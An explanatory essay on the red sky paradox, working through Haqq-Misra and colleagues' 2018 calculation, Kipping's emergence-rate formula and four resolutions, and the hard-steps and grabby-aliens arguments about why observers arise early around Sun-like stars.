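# The red sky paradox: why we orbit a yellow star and not a red dwarf

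## The puzzle and its first calculation

The red sky paradox is the puzzle of why we orbit a yellow star when most stars are red dwarfs. Red dwarfs are smaller, cooler and dimmer than the Sun and burn for far longer, and many have rocky planets at distances where water could stay liquid. If observers, meaning beings able to ask which kind of star they orbit, arise as readily on those planets as on planets like Earth, most observers should see a red sun. The astronomer David Kipping named the puzzle in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021). Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf had already tried to quantify it in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (2018).

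### Stars, lifetimes and the habitable zone

Astronomers sort stars by surface temperature into types O, B, A, F, G, K and M, from hottest to coolest. On the main sequence, the long stable phase in which a star fuses hydrogen in its core, this order also runs from heaviest to lightest. The Sun is a G dwarf ("dwarf" means only that the star is on the main sequence), and a red dwarf is an M dwarf.

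| Type | Mass (Sun = 1) | Share of all stars | Time on the main sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, B and A | above 1.6 | under 1% | under 2 billion years |
| F, G and K (Sun-like) | 0.55 to 1.6 | about 21% | a few billion to about 60 billion years |
| M (red dwarfs) | 0.08 to 0.55 | about 75% | about 60 billion to 10 trillion years |

The mass limits are Kipping's, and the longer lifetimes follow from formulas in his later paper, *Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025). The shares come from *The Solar Neighborhood XLV* (Winters and colleagues 2019); giants and white dwarfs make up the remainder. *The Solar Neighborhood LVI* (LeBlanc, Johns and colleagues 2026), which catalogued 3,352 red dwarf systems within about 80 light years, also puts the red dwarf share at 75%. Red dwarfs outnumber Sun-like stars by nearly four to one in these counts, and by five to one in the model of stellar masses that Kipping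 uses. No red dwarf is bright enough to see with the naked eye.

A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel divided by the rate at which it burns that fuel, and its brightness tracks that rate. *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (Shields, Ballard and Johnson, 2016) assumes that brightness falls with the cube of the mass towards the bottom of the main sequence. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass then has a tenth of the fuel and burns it at a thousandth of the rate, so it lasts a hundred times as long. Mixing extends its life by roughly another factor of ten. The Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen, because the layers above the core do not mix with it. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996) describes how stars below about a quarter of the Sun's mass mix from centre to surface, so all their hydrogen can reach the core. Together, the two effects give the smaller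 star a life of about ten trillion years, against ten billion for the Sun. No red dwarf has yet run out of hydrogen, because the universe is only 13.8 billion years old.

Stars much heavier than the Sun don't raise this puzzle, because they are rare and burn out within two billion years, while observers took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth.

The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a rocky planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could keep liquid water on its surface. A dim star's habitable zone is close to the star and narrow in kilometres. How much this narrowness matters is one of the main points in dispute.

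### From star counts to a surprise

Star counts make our situation surprising only when combined with a rule about what to expect of our own position. The traditional rule is the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our place in the universe is not privileged and so should be a fair example of the places where observers live. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that this principle can be taken too far. Humans need liquid water, so it would be no great coincidence that we live on a wet planet even if most planets were dry. We could only have found ourselves somewhere that supports observers, so the comparison has to be with other such places.

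They therefore adopt the self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2002: one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all the observers in one's reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom one counts oneself a random member, and it takes in the past and the future as well as the present. A good deal depends on where one draws its edge. Ants vastly outnumber people, so if ants belonged to the class, being born human would be an enormous fluke. (Russell Standish has used exactly this reasoning to argue that ants are not conscious.)

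Haqq-Misra and colleagues count anyone with "the cognitive ability to meaningfully comprehend modern scholarly information" as an observer. Someone who has never heard of a red dwarf still qualifies, provided that a competent teacher could explain the subject to them. Early members of the genus *Homo* and any extraterrestrials with whom we could communicate qualify on the same terms, but giraffes do not.

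With these pieces the argument runs as follows.

1. Red dwarfs are more numerous than Sun-like stars.
2. Red dwarfs last longer, so their planets have more time in which to produce observers.
3. Red dwarfs have habitable planets about as often as Sun-like stars do, and such a planet is as likely to produce observers in any given stretch of time.
4. We should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers.
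5. So most observers orbit red dwarfs, and it is surprising that we do not.

It is well established that red dwarfs are abundant and long-lived. Nobody knows whether their planets produce observers as readily as Earth did, and stellar flares and early water loss are among the reasons for doubt. The choice of sampling rule is philosophical, and it also determines how much the long lifetimes matter. Nearly all of the extra time that red dwarfs last is in the future, so it makes our position odd only if the sample includes future observers.

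### The calculation of 2018

In 2016, Loeb, Batista and Sloan asked why we live near a star like the Sun now rather than near a smaller one in the distant future. Haqq-Misra and colleagues later turned the question into two calculations, one for observers in the present era and one for observers across all time. They compared only G, K and M dwarfs. They left out F dwarfs and hotter stars because they reasoned that evolution needs at least a few billion years of steady conditions.

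They used shares of 7% for G dwarfs, 12% for K dwarfs and 77% for M dwarfs. A later census, *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé and colleagues, 2021), supports these figures. Excluding the Sun, it lists 18 G, 38 K and 249 M stars within 33 light years, or 6%, 12% and 79% of the stars of types A to M.

For the planets they used the width of the habitable zone as a measure of how much habitable room each star offers. Climate models give the edges of the zone as amounts of starlight, in units of what Earth receives. A planet of a G dwarf stays habitable between 1.1 and 0.35 units, one of a K dwarf between 1.0 and 0.26, and one of an M dwarf between 1.5 and 0.25. Starlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the distance of each edge is the square root of the star's luminosity divided by the light received there. The authors set the luminosity of a K dwarf at a tenth, and that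 of an M dwarf at a hundredth, of a G dwarf's. In astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun) the widths are then:

- G dwarfs: √(1/0.35) − √(1/1.1) = 0.74 AU
- K dwarfs: √(0.1/0.26) − √(0.1/1.0) = 0.30 AU
- M dwarfs: √(0.01/0.25) − √(0.01/1.5) = 0.12 AU

(The printed formula for M dwarfs has 0.35 where it should have 0.25, but the width of 0.12 is right.)

Haqq-Misra and colleagues then assumed that each type of star's share of inhabited planets is proportional to the number of such stars multiplied by the width of their habitable zone. For the all-time version, they also multiplied by the stars' lifetime, taking 10¹⁰ years for G dwarfs, 10¹¹ for K dwarfs and 10¹³ for M dwarfs. They ran each version twice, once with red dwarfs as habitable as other stars and once with red dwarfs barren. They call the resulting shares "likelihoods" and use them to derive the "posterior odds"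 on which they base their conclusions.

| Case | Share around G, K and M dwarfs | Odds, K against G | Odds, M against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, red dwarfs habitable | 29%, 20%, 51% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Present, red dwarfs barren | 59%, 41%, 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| All time, red dwarfs habitable | 0.056%, 0.39%, over 99% | 4.0 | 160 |
| All time, red dwarfs barren | 13%, 87%, 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

For the present era, they concluded that we should expect to orbit a G dwarf. They put the likelihood of our orbiting a red dwarf "about ninety percent lower" than that of a G dwarf if red dwarfs are habitable. If red dwarfs are uninhabitable, the only alternative is a K dwarf, which is nearly half as likely as a G dwarf. Across all time, our position is unlikely if red dwarfs are habitable, with odds of more than a hundred to one in favour of a red dwarf in the future. If red dwarfs are uninhabitable, our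 position is a slight fluke, since a K dwarf was four times as likely.

The authors could accept a one-in-a-hundred coincidence, which they compared to having red hair. But they doubted that this explanation was satisfying, and thought the calculation might be a sign that planets around red dwarfs are less suitable for life.

### What the odds measure

There is a difficulty with those odds. They compare the chance that a given red dwarf has an inhabited planet with the chance that a given G dwarf has one. To get from shares to odds, the authors divide by the number of stars of each type, and the star counts cancel:

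(0.07 / 0.77) × (0.77 × 0.12) / (0.07 × 0.74) = 0.12 / 0.74 = 0.16

The 0.16 is the ratio of the two zone widths, and the 160 is that ratio multiplied by 1,000 for red dwarfs' longer lifetimes. The great number of red dwarfs, which gave rise to the puzzle, affects neither figure.

The paper's title asks something else, namely why *we* are where we are, and for that one needs the share of observers who orbit each kind of star. The likelihoods already supply it, if one lets inhabited planets stand in for observers. For the present era:

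- G dwarfs: 0.07 × 0.74 = 0.052
- K dwarfs: 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.036
- M dwarfs: 0.77 × 0.12 = 0.092

The total is 0.180, of which G dwarfs make up 29% and red dwarfs 51%. An observer today is therefore nearly twice as likely to orbit a red dwarf as a G dwarf, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. Still, an outcome with a 29% chance needs no special explanation. Extending the calculation to all time means multiplying the three products by relative lifetimes of 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The G dwarf share then becomes 0.000052 / 0.0928, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 1,800). This reading is an inference from the published figures, and neither Haqq-Misra and colleagues nor Kipping put it this way.

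The figure of 1 in 1,800 is so low partly because it is based on a lifetime of ten trillion years for all red dwarfs, and only the smallest last that long. With the average lifetime Kipping uses, 651 billion years, the same arithmetic gives about 1 in 120.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that events with a chance of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000, happen all the time. That is largely because there are so many occasions for them, whereas here we have a single observation. It seems more useful to ask whether some other hypothesis makes the observation much less surprising. The Bayes factor measures this as how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Its size here depends mostly on whether we count future observers. Counting them, the paper's all-time likelihoods give a 13% probability of finding ourselves around a G dwarf if red dwarfs are barren and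 0.056% if they are habitable, a Bayes factor of about 225. Using Kipping's average lifetime reduces it to about 16. For the present era alone, the probabilities are 59% and 29%, a factor of two, which is hardly evidence.

### Kipping's two objections

Kipping criticizes the calculation's inputs. He first argues that the width of the habitable zone is a poor stand-in for the number of habitable planets, because planets do not occur at the same rate around every type of star and may differ in composition, satellites or rate of impacts. The 2018 paper's own introduction supports this. It gives the occurrence of rocky planets in the habitable zone as about 20% for red dwarfs and 22% for G and K dwarfs, whereas the zone widths imply a ratio of about one to six. Planets of small stars can orbit very close together. The red dwarf TRAPPIST-1, for example, has seven within 0.063 AU. Replacing the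 widths with those occurrence rates lowers the present-day share of G dwarfs from 29% to 8%. The paper also cites lower occurrence estimates for G dwarfs, which would reduce their share further.

The other objection is that a planet's chance of ever becoming inhabited can't keep growing in proportion to its star's lifetime. Suppose that a planet of a Sun-like star has a 5% chance, and that red dwarfs live 100 times as long. Weighting by lifetime would then give a red dwarf planet a 500% chance, which is impossible. The true chance levels off as it approaches 100%, as it does in Kipping's own formula. The 2018 method therefore exaggerates the advantage of red dwarfs when observers arise easily, but the difference is small when they are very rare, because a tiny chance grows almost in proportion to the time available.

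The strength of this objection depends on what is being counted. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the numbers in the red sky paradox refer to individual observers, planets with life or civilisations. A planet's probability of becoming inhabited cannot exceed 1, but a planet could remain inhabited for 100 times as long and have something like 100 times as many observers over its history. Under the self-sampling assumption, we sample from individual observers, so weighting by lifetime might be defensible if individuals are being counted. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues framed their hypothesis in terms of whether a planet is inhabited, and Kipping's objection to that version is right.

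### If there are no observers like us in the future

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also suggested that observers in our reference class may not exist in the far future. The present-day figures would then apply instead of the all-time ones, and we should again expect to find ourselves around a G dwarf. This could happen in several ways. Humans could die out, or evolve or engineer themselves into something very different. David Haussler had proposed in 2016 that civilisations will soon be in permanent contact with one another, after which nobody would need to wonder about their place among other observers. Or life around long-lived stars might develop and think much more slowly than we do, so that its observers would not be observers in our sense.

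This fits awkwardly with the authors' own definition of the class. It is supposed to include anyone who can follow modern scholarship, and they concede that our descendants would probably be at least as intelligent as we are. A change in humanity also wouldn't exclude beings who evolve independently around a red dwarf a trillion years from now. Our own date does little to rule them out. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* argues that observers around red dwarfs could still lie largely in the future, unless one assumes beforehand that observers around the two kinds of star exist at similar times. Excluding them from the sample requires a reason why they never arise, either because their planets are unsuitable or because something else prevents them. Given such a reason, the G dwarf share returns to at least the 29% of the present-day calculation, or to 8% if planet counts replace zone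 widths.

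## Kipping's formula and his four resolutions

Kipping (2021) rebuilt the calculation so that no planet's chance of producing observers could exceed 100%. His formula gives a chance between 1 in 6 and 1 in 100 of finding ourselves around a Sun-like star, depending on how readily observers arise.

### Building the formula

Kipping starts with a single habitable planet, meaning one that would eventually produce observers if its star shone steadily for long enough. He assumes that observers are equally likely to arise at any time while conditions remain suitable. The emergence rate, λ, is the chance per billion years that a habitable planet without observers produces them. It covers every step from the first chemistry to beings who can ask about their star.

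Suppose the planet has a habitable window of length T, and divide it into many short steps of length dt. The chance that no observers arise in one step is 1 − λdt. The chance that none arise in any of the T/dt steps is (1 − λdt) multiplied by itself T/dt times, which approaches exp(−λT) as the steps shrink. The planet therefore produces observers with probability

1 − exp(−λT)

When λT is small, the probability is almost equal to λT, so a planet with twice the time has about twice the chance. When λT is large, it is close to 1 and more time adds almost nothing.

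The next step is to weight each kind of star by its numbers. Kipping assumes that red dwarfs and Sun-like stars have habitable planets equally often, so the number of stars (n) can stand in for the number of planets. Writing G for Sun-like stars and M for red dwarfs, and dividing by the total so that the two probabilities add up to 1, he gets

P(Sun-like) = n_G(1 − exp(−λT_G)) / [n_G(1 − exp(−λT_G)) + n_M(1 − exp(−λT_M))]

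He leaves out brown dwarfs, stellar remnants and planets without a star. Observers in such places would only make our position odder.

### The inputs and what they give

Kipping takes n_M/n_G to be 4.97, from a standard model of the masses of newborn stars. For the windows, he uses the average main-sequence lifetime of the stars in each group, which gives T_G = 31 billion years and T_M = 651 billion years. T_G is longer than the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years because the Sun-like group extends down to 0.55 solar masses, where a star lasts about 60 billion years, and small K dwarfs are more common than stars as heavy as the Sun.

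At λ = 0.01 per billion years, for example, a planet orbiting a Sun-like star has a 1 − exp(−0.31) = 27% chance of producing observers, and one orbiting a red dwarf has a 1 − exp(−6.51) = 99.9% chance. Our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star is then 0.267 / (0.267 + 4.97 × 0.999), or 5.1%.

| λ per billion years | Sun-like stars' planets that produce observers | Red dwarfs' planets that produce observers | Chance of orbiting a Sun-like star |
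|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | almost none | almost none | 0.95% (1 in 105) |
| 0.001 | 3% | 48% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 100% | 16% |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 17% (1 in 6) |

In the slow limit, red dwarfs' greater numbers and longer lifetimes both matter, giving about 104 (4.97 × 651/31) inhabited red dwarf planets for each one around a Sun-like star. In the fast limit, every habitable planet produces observers, so only the numbers matter. The transition happens around λ = 0.03, or one emergence per 31 billion years.

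These inputs are rough. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping acknowledges that the earlier paper ignored the history of star formation and averaged stellar ages crudely. At intermediate rates, using one average lifetime also slightly overstates how likely red dwarfs are to produce observers. The longest-lived ones are almost certain to produce observers well before they die, so their remaining time barely adds to that likelihood but still raises the average lifetime.

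A larger uncertainty is whether to count inhabited planets, as the formula does, or individual observers, as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* recommends. The two counts give the same answer only if inhabited planets have the same expected population around both kinds of star. Otherwise, we might orbit a yellow star only because Sun-like stars produce more individuals, not more civilisations. But if civilisations lasted as long as their stars, red dwarfs would have more observers in proportion to their longer lives, and our chance of orbiting a yellow star would be about 1 in 100 even in the fast limit. The figure of 1 in 6 therefore requires that civilisations around red dwarfs do not last much longer than others.

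### Four ways out

In Kipping's resolution I, red dwarfs are as suitable as other stars, and we are in the minority by chance. This takes only a 1-in-6 coincidence if observers arise fast, but a 1-in-100 coincidence if they arise slowly. Kipping thought the latter possible but "hardly satisfying", because it conflicts with the Copernican principle.

The other three resolutions each change one term in the formula: the emergence rate (II), the habitable window (III) or the number of habitable planets (IV). Kipping counts the paradox as resolved when an observer is at least as likely to orbit a Sun-like star as a red dwarf. For resolution II, with separate rates λ_G and λ_M, that condition is

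n_G(1 − exp(−λ_G T_G)) ≥ n_M(1 − exp(−λ_M T_M))

Dividing by n_M and rearranging gives

exp(−λ_M T_M) ≥ 1 − (n_G/n_M)(1 − exp(−λ_G T_G))

Taking logarithms and dividing by −T_M, which reverses the inequality, gives the highest rate that red dwarfs can have:

λ_M ≤ −(1/T_M) × ln[1 − (n_G/n_M)(1 − exp(−λ_G T_G))]

If λ_G is very small, 1 − exp(−λ_G T_G) is nearly λ_G T_G, and −ln(1 − y) is nearly y for any small y. The limit then simplifies to

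λ_M/λ_G ≤ (n_G T_G)/(n_M T_M) = 31 / (4.97 × 651) ≈ 1/104

So observers would have to arise about 100 times more slowly on red dwarf planets. At higher rates the requirement is stricter, because most planets of Sun-like stars already produce observers and raising λ_G further adds few more. The same steps give the thresholds for the other two resolutions.

| Resolution | What must be true if λ is very low | What must be true if λ is 0.1 (for Sun-like stars, in II) |
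|---|---|---|
| II: slower emergence | Red dwarf rate at least 104 times lower | At least 300 times lower |
| III: shorter window | Red dwarf window at most 6.2 billion years | At most 2.1 billion years |
| IV: fewer habitable planets | Habitable planets at least 104 times rarer around red dwarfs | At least 5 times rarer |

Kipping's threshold for resolution III is a red dwarf window no more than a fifth as long as the Sun-like one. The Sun-like window is 31 billion years, so the red dwarf window can be at most 6.2 billion years, about a hundredth of the 651 billion years that red dwarfs last on average. At low λ, all three resolutions require the same 104-fold reduction for red dwarfs.

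The shortening in resolution III also has to affect red dwarfs in particular. If something about planets themselves, such as the cooling of their interiors, ended every window after 10 billion years, red dwarfs would lose their advantage in time but would still be more numerous. Our chance would rise to 1 in 6, which is still short of Kipping's threshold.

Even odds is a demanding standard. Kipping notes that one could choose another confidence level, but thinks his simple model doesn't justify the refinement. The choice makes a great difference, because at low λ a red dwarf handicap of 5.5 would raise our chance from 1% to 5%, and a handicap of 12 to 10%. Kipping also points out that the resolutions can be combined, and at low λ their effects multiply. Emergence five times slower, a window five times shorter and habitable planets four times rarer would together give a factor of 100, though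 none of these differences is extreme.

Kipping thought resolution IV might be the first to gain observational support. The Kepler space telescope, which supplied the main planet counts, observed few of the smallest red dwarfs, although they are the majority. If surveys found that these stars rarely have temperate, Earth-sized planets, that would support resolution IV. Finding plenty of such planets would not refute resolution IV, because they might still be unsuitable in other ways. The paper's abstract assigns this test to resolution II, but its conclusion assigns it to IV.

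To test resolution III, he suggested checking whether Earth-sized planets in the habitable zones of red dwarfs are consistently runaway greenhouses, so hot that their oceans have evaporated. This might be possible with the James Webb Space Telescope. He doubted that any mission yet conceived could test resolution II directly, because it is a claim about how life evolves elsewhere. Support for it might come only from eliminating the alternatives.

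### Does Earth's history rule out fast emergence?

Kipping gives two reasons for doubting that fast emergence explains why we orbit a yellow star. One is that observers took 4.4 billion years to appear on Earth. The other is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if they should be common.

The argument from Earth's history depends on what counts as fast. In the formula, a rate of 0.1 per billion years is already fast enough to give us a 16% chance of orbiting a yellow star. At that rate the average wait for observers is 10 billion years, more than twice as long as Earth took. Earth's history conflicts only with much higher rates.

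Kipping's supplement contains the means to check this. If observers must arise within a window T, the probability density for their arriving at time t is

λ exp(−λt) / (1 − exp(−λT))

The values for Earth come from an earlier paper, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020). Kipping counted from 4.4 billion years ago, when minerals show that Earth had liquid water. He ended the count 0.9 billion years from now, when falling carbon dioxide is expected to kill off plants and the animals that depend on them. So t is 4.4 billion years and T is 5.3 billion years.

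Putting different rates into this expression shows that Earth's timing is only weak evidence about λ. Our arrival time is 1.2 times as probable with λ close to zero as with λ at 0.1, 1.7 times as probable as with λ at 0.26, and 15 times as probable as with λ at 1. Very low rates do well because the calculation assumes that we exist, and if observers arise at all on a planet where they are very unlikely, they are equally likely to do so at any point in the window. The ratio of 1.2 is far too small to count against λ = 0.1, the rate at which the paradox mostly disappears. These ratios are not in the paper but follow directly from its expression.

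The supplement also gives a posterior distribution for λ (the probability of each value given the evidence), with a median of 0.26 per billion years. At that rate, Kipping's formula gives a 17% chance of orbiting a Sun-like star, so half of the distribution lies firmly in the fast regime. Kipping cites the median to show that very low rates are compatible with Earth's history. They are, but only about 2.4% of the distribution lies below 0.01, where our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star drops under 5%.

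That 2.4% is not strong evidence for fast emergence either, because a posterior also depends on the prior, the probabilities one assigns before seeing the evidence. According to the supplement, the calculation uses a prior from the 2020 paper, which puts most of its weight on planets being either almost certain to produce observers or almost certain not to. But the printed posterior formula omits this prior, which amounts to treating all values of λ as equally likely beforehand. With the stated prior included, the median falls to about 0.06 and the share below 0.01 rises to 21%. The red sky formula still gives about 1 in 7 at this lower median.

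Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had shown how much such choices matter when estimating how often life begins. A flat prior favors high rates, making a rate below 0.001 a hundred times less likely than a rate below 0.1 before any evidence is considered. They preferred a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range of λ and so favors no order of magnitude. This prior requires a lowest possible rate, and they used values from about one origin of life per 200 stars to one in the observable universe. Applying the same priors to Kipping's rate for observers gives the following results.

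| Prior for λ | Share of the posterior below 0.01 per billion years |
|---|---|
| Flat (the posterior as printed) | 2.4% |
| The prior Kipping names | 21% |
| Log-uniform, lowest rate 10⁻³ | 41% |
| Log-uniform, lowest rate 10⁻¹¹ | 86% |
| Log-uniform, lowest rate 10⁻²² | 93% |

Kipping rejected log-uniform priors in 2020 because the answer depends on a lower limit that nobody can set objectively. His preferred prior avoids an explicit limit, but someone who thinks that observers might arise on one planet in a trillion has no reason to adopt it. We can't use Earth's history to choose between the two kinds of prior.

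The Fermi paradox is a better reason for doubting fast emergence. At λ = 0.1, about 41% of habitable planets would produce observers within 5.3 billion years, the length of Earth's window. Even at λ = 0.001, about one in 190 would. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, and if about a sixth of them have a suitable planet, as Kipping's figure for red dwarfs suggests, that lower rate would still produce tens of millions of civilisations. The rate would have to be far lower for rarity alone to explain the silence. But we may be able to infer little from the silence so far. Kipping compares searches to date to examining a large bathtub of water from Earth's oceans.

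If red dwarfs are as suitable as other stars, we are 17 times as likely to orbit a Sun-like star at λ = 0.1 as at a very low rate, so our star is evidence for the higher rate. This outweighs the factor of 1.2 from Earth's timing, though a strong enough prior for rarity would outweigh both. Someone who is confident that observers are extremely rare therefore has the most reason to look for something that makes red dwarfs less suitable.

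### Counting only observers up to now

Like the all-time figures of 2018, Kipping's 1 in 100 depends on counting observers who do not exist yet.

To see how much, cap every star's lifetime at 13.8 billion years. All red dwarfs reach the cap, so T_M becomes 13.8. Some of the heavier Sun-like stars die sooner, which brings T_G to about 11.5. The slow limit is then

11.5 / (11.5 + 4.97 × 13.8) = 0.14

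or 1 in 7. The fast limit remains 1 in 6, so the emergence rate hardly matters any more. The calculation treats all stars as having formed at the beginning of the universe, and later births would narrow the gap between the two windows further. Kipping does not give this version, but it needs only his formula, his star counts and standard stellar lifetimes. An outcome with a chance of 1 in 7 does not call for a special explanation.

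Leaving out future observers does not remove the surprise, however. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* shows that the joint probability of our star and our date can be calculated in two ways that must give the same result. One is to multiply the probability of living at this date by the probability of orbiting a Sun-like star given that date. The other is to multiply the probability of orbiting a Sun-like star by the probability of living at this date given that star.

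In Kipping's slow limit, for example, 1 in 105 of the planets that ever produce observers orbits a Sun-like star, and 37% of those produce them by now. Equivalently, 1 in 41 of all the planets that ever produce observers does so by now, and 1 in 7 of those orbits a Sun-like star. Either way, about 1 in 285 both orbits a Sun-like star and produces observers by now. Considering only observers up to now makes our star unremarkable, but if observers are rare, our early date still needs explaining, at odds of 1 in 41. If λ is 0.1 instead, the date is not odd, because about three-quarters of the planets that ever produce observers would do so within 13.8 billion years.

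## Our early date and the grabby-aliens explanation

It is odd that we orbit a yellow star, and also odd that we live so early. Stars will shine for about ten trillion years, and we are living 13.8 billion years in, or 0.14% of the way through. The two oddities are related because nearly all the stars still shining in the distant future will be red dwarfs, so an explanation of our date might also explain our star. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed an explanation of our date in 2021. In their view, expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so observers like us must arise early or not at all.

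### How early we are

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated when life is most likely to exist. For each date, they added up the stars that had formed by then and were still shining, using the history of star formation, the mix of stellar masses and the lifetime of a star of each mass. They assumed that all stars have the same chance of having an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone, and that all such planets have the same chance of having life, so neither chance affects the result.

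If every star down to 0.08 solar masses can host life, life is most likely to exist near stars of about 0.1 solar masses, about ten trillion years from now, and only about 0.1% of the total probability falls before the present. If only stars close to the Sun's mass can host life, the probability peaks now, but including stars down to a quarter of a solar mass moves the peak about a hundredfold later. Loeb and colleagues concluded that if life near the Sun is typical, conditions around low-mass stars must be hazardous to life.

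The peak comes late partly because the model gives the probability per logarithmic interval of time, so the stretch from one to ten trillion years counts as one interval, just like the stretch from one to ten billion. In the model, most stars have already formed, and there are nearly as many habitable planets now as in any later year, so we are early only because so many years are still to come.

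The 0.1% is also much lower than the 1 in 41 that follows from Kipping's slow limit, mainly because the formulas of Loeb and colleagues give stars an average life of about four trillion years, while Kipping gives red dwarfs 651 billion. The mass function printed by Loeb and colleagues contributes to the difference. It makes stars above 0.55 solar masses less than 1% of the total, but star counts put them at about a fifth. A realistic mix would roughly double the 0.1%, which would still leave us very early.

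### Why extra time might matter even more

Loeb and colleagues treat all the years of a planet's life alike. If observers can arise only after a series of unlikely events, a long-lived planet has a much larger advantage. This idea goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that observers took about half of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime to appear. If they usually evolved much faster than that, we should have found ourselves on a younger Earth. If they usually took about as long as a star lasts, two unrelated processes would have the same timescale by coincidence. Carter preferred the possibility that observers usually take far longer to evolve than their star lasts. Almost no planets would then produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their star died.

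He attributed the delay to hard steps, evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet has. Suppose that a planet has time T and that one hard step would take a₁ on average. The chance of completing it is about T/a₁. If there is a second step, with average a₂, and the first happens at time t, the chance of completing the second in the time left is (T − t)/a₂. Adding up over all possible values of t gives

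T² / (2a₁a₂)

Each further step adds another factor of T. For n steps, the chance is Tⁿ divided by n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2ⁿ.

Requiring several hard steps makes the red sky paradox far worse. On Kipping's averages, red dwarfs are 4.97 times as numerous as Sun-like stars and last 21 times as long, so the odds in favour of a red dwarf are 4.97 × 21ⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. One hard step gives odds of 104 to 1, the same as in Kipping's slow limit. Two give about 2,200 to 1, and three about 46,000 to 1.

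These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on the steps remaining hard even over 651 billion years. Three steps that each take 100 billion years on average would be hard for a planet orbiting a Sun-like star, but a typical red dwarf planet would probably complete all of them. The odds would then be about 1,200 to 1.

### How many hard steps there were

On planets where all n steps succeed, the steps divide the available time into n + 1 parts that are equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The last step should therefore come about n/(n + 1) of the way through. Carter's figures put us slightly under halfway, which suggests one step. In later models of Earth's climate, complex life has only about another billion years, which puts us about four-fifths of the way through. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, derives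 three to six steps from this.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated n from two intervals in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Earth's window for life is about 5.4 billion years long, and about 1.1 billion years remain. If the remaining time is one of n + 1 equal parts of the window, n is 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5 by the same method. They settled on 6 as a middle estimate.

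Neither interval is strong evidence about n. The first is weak evidence because the times of hard steps vary widely around their averages. The probability density for finishing a fraction f of the way through is n × fⁿ⁻¹, so finishing four-fifths of the way through is only twice as probable with four steps as with one. The second is evidence about n only if the origin of life was itself a hard step. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) puts the odds at 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, based on evidence that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago.

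There may have been no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) examines the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and humans. They are fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts, and each seems to have happened only once. But an event that happened only once wasn't necessarily improbable. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to make it may have taken over the niche and kept out later ones.

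Mills and colleagues argue instead that the environment determined when each evolutionary innovation appeared. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, for example, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Each innovation may have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

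Watson accepts part of this. In his revised model, the environment needs about 1.5 billion years in total to respond to earlier steps before later ones can happen, which reduces the estimated number of hard steps to two or three. He still thinks photosynthesis was a hard step, and probably complex cells too. He also sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, which suggests that our own origin was unlikely. Telescopes might settle the dispute, because Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson expects us to find almost none.

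If Mills and colleagues are right that a suitable planet produces observers after a few billion years of fairly predictable change, the red sky paradox is much milder. Both kinds of star last long enough for that, so the paradox rests only on the 5-to-1 difference in their numbers.

### The deadline

Hanson and colleagues think that hard steps make our arrival too early to be chance. They calculated when advanced life should appear, given that stars form at different dates, planets last for different lengths of time, and the chance of advanced life grows as the nth power of a planet's age. The table gives their results, assuming that planets of light and heavy stars are equally suitable for life.

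| Hard steps | Longest time a planet stays habitable | Share of advanced life that has appeared by now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 8.4% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| Any number | over a trillion years | under 1% |

Strongly favouring heavier stars makes little difference. It raises the limit in the first row to 12.4%, and the last row still holds for any n above 1.5. According to the paper's abstract, over 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and no planet lasts more than 50 billion years. That claim is too strong for the third row, where n is 6 and up to a tenth of advanced life has already appeared. We hardly need aliens to explain a 1-in-10 coincidence. The puzzle is severe only if some planets stay habitable for far longer than Earth will, and the obvious candidates are planets around red dwarfs.

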